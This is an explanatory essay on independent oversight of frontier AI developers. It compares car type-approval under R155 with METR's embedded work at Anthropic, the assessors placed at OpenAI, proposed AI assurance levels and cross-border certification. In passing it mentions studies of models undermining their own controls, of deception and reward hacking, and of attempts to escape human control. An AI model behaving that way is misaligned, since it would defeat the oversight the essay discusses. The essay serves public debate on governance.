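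Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access employee-like. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

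The change is clearer in comparison with METR's earlier work. Anthropic had published a document that, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

METR reviewed that August 2026 risk report in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

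The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI authority with a rule like R155's paragraph 5.1.4, on insufficient information, might have had to refuse approval even if it suspected the model was safe.

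METR got much more information for its next assessment, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. It could also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but says those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

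Readers therefore have to take much on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a particular problem in a young field. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra also thinks that researchers can't develop standards from judgements whose basis they can't see. R155's database suggests a partial remedy. Assessors could share their methods and evidence with one another in confidence, so that at least some outsiders could challenge them.

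### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also include dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

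Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longer of the two pilots whose length is public. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

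OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but also considers the promise unfulfilled.

The case for having assessors work inside a company is strong. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells services in this field and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates support it.

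Embedded work also takes a lot of labour. Six people working about 85 days each is about 510 person-days, more than ten times the maximum Italy allows for auditing a carmaker. Apollo's pilot also covers only one kind of risk. If eight developers each needed a permanent team of six, an authority would need 48 specialists and would have to compete with those developers to hire them.

### How much an audit can establish

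An audit can range from reading a company's report to searching its records for lies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, which they consider the best current practice as of January 2026, the auditor relies fairly heavily on what the company provides and mainly judges a particular system. They recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at the organisation. The companies closest to the frontier should reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, the kind of deception European authorities failed to detect at Volkswagen.

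The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer held. Plover's approval might then have lapsed when its filters failed, without waiting for the yearly report.

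Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the American board that has overseen the accountants of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A similar nonprofit for AI could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain business from such a system but would also be supervised under it.

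### Independence, money and the power to refuse

The main arrangements compare as follows:

| | R155 authority | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Carmaker, from the countries that apply R155 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Company, under standard terms that limit shopping around |
| Access | Enough to judge the company and vehicle, including trade secrets | Employee-like | Agreed scope | Increases with the assurance level |
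| Publication | Other authorities can see the file | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Summary for the public; full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No | Not part of the proposal |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and has only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic allows.

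The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold shows that it can reach conclusions the company may dislike, but not what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic should stop selling a model.

Payment puts a different pressure on assessors. Carmakers pay for their approvals and can take their next model to another country's authority. An auditor that depends on a few large developers could lose much of its income by failing one of them. For this reason, Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, and Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the company. METR relies heavily on donations, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donations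 make it less dependent on any developer, but a government could not plan a permanent inspection system around donors' goodwill. It could instead charge all developers a levy and choose the assessors itself.

R155's technical services are a model for combining private expertise with public power. In a hypothetical AI scheme, METR or Apollo could do similar work for an authority, with a legal right to information that did not depend on a contract with the developer. The authority would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad assessment.

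### Accepting another country's AI certificate

If countries each assessed every frontier model, they would compete for the same few specialists, and developers would repeat much of the same work. Type approval avoids this by making countries accept each other's decisions. Doing the same for AI would require them to trust each other's assessors.

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a way to build that trust in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country had adopted and was enforcing agreed standards, and the country's own regulator would supervise its developers. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

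Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States makes its own assessments. In May 2021, the United States downgraded Mexico's aviation authority. Mexican airlines couldn't add US routes until September 2023, which gave them a strong reason to want a better regulator at home.

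Under the 1958 Agreement, a member can dispute a particular approval, but no international inspector visits the authority that granted it to decide whether its approvals should be accepted at all. The proposal by Trager and colleagues includes such inspections, so it would address the danger that developers choose the most lenient country, but it would also require much more political agreement. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, are both outside the 1958 Agreement, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary testing. If neither joined an import ban, participating countries would lose access to most frontier models. Goods that merely involved AI somewhere in production would also be hard to identify.

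Countries would also have to measure the same things. In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Vehicle authorities handle such differences by exchanging their methods. AI authorities would find that harder when testing whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, because they would want to keep parts of those tests secret, even from some allies.

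A smaller group of countries could begin by accepting one another's developer certificates, because auditing a company requires long visits and access to its staff. Each country would keep the right to test hosted models before allowing their sale. Larkfield would then undergo one company audit, and a Finnish authority could still check Plover's filters in Finnish. Different authorities could then issue the certificate and the approval, which is the arrangement Germany wants to end for cars. The countries would therefore have to agree from the start who receives Larkfield's reports, and let an authority that finds a fault demand a new audit from the one that issued the certificate.
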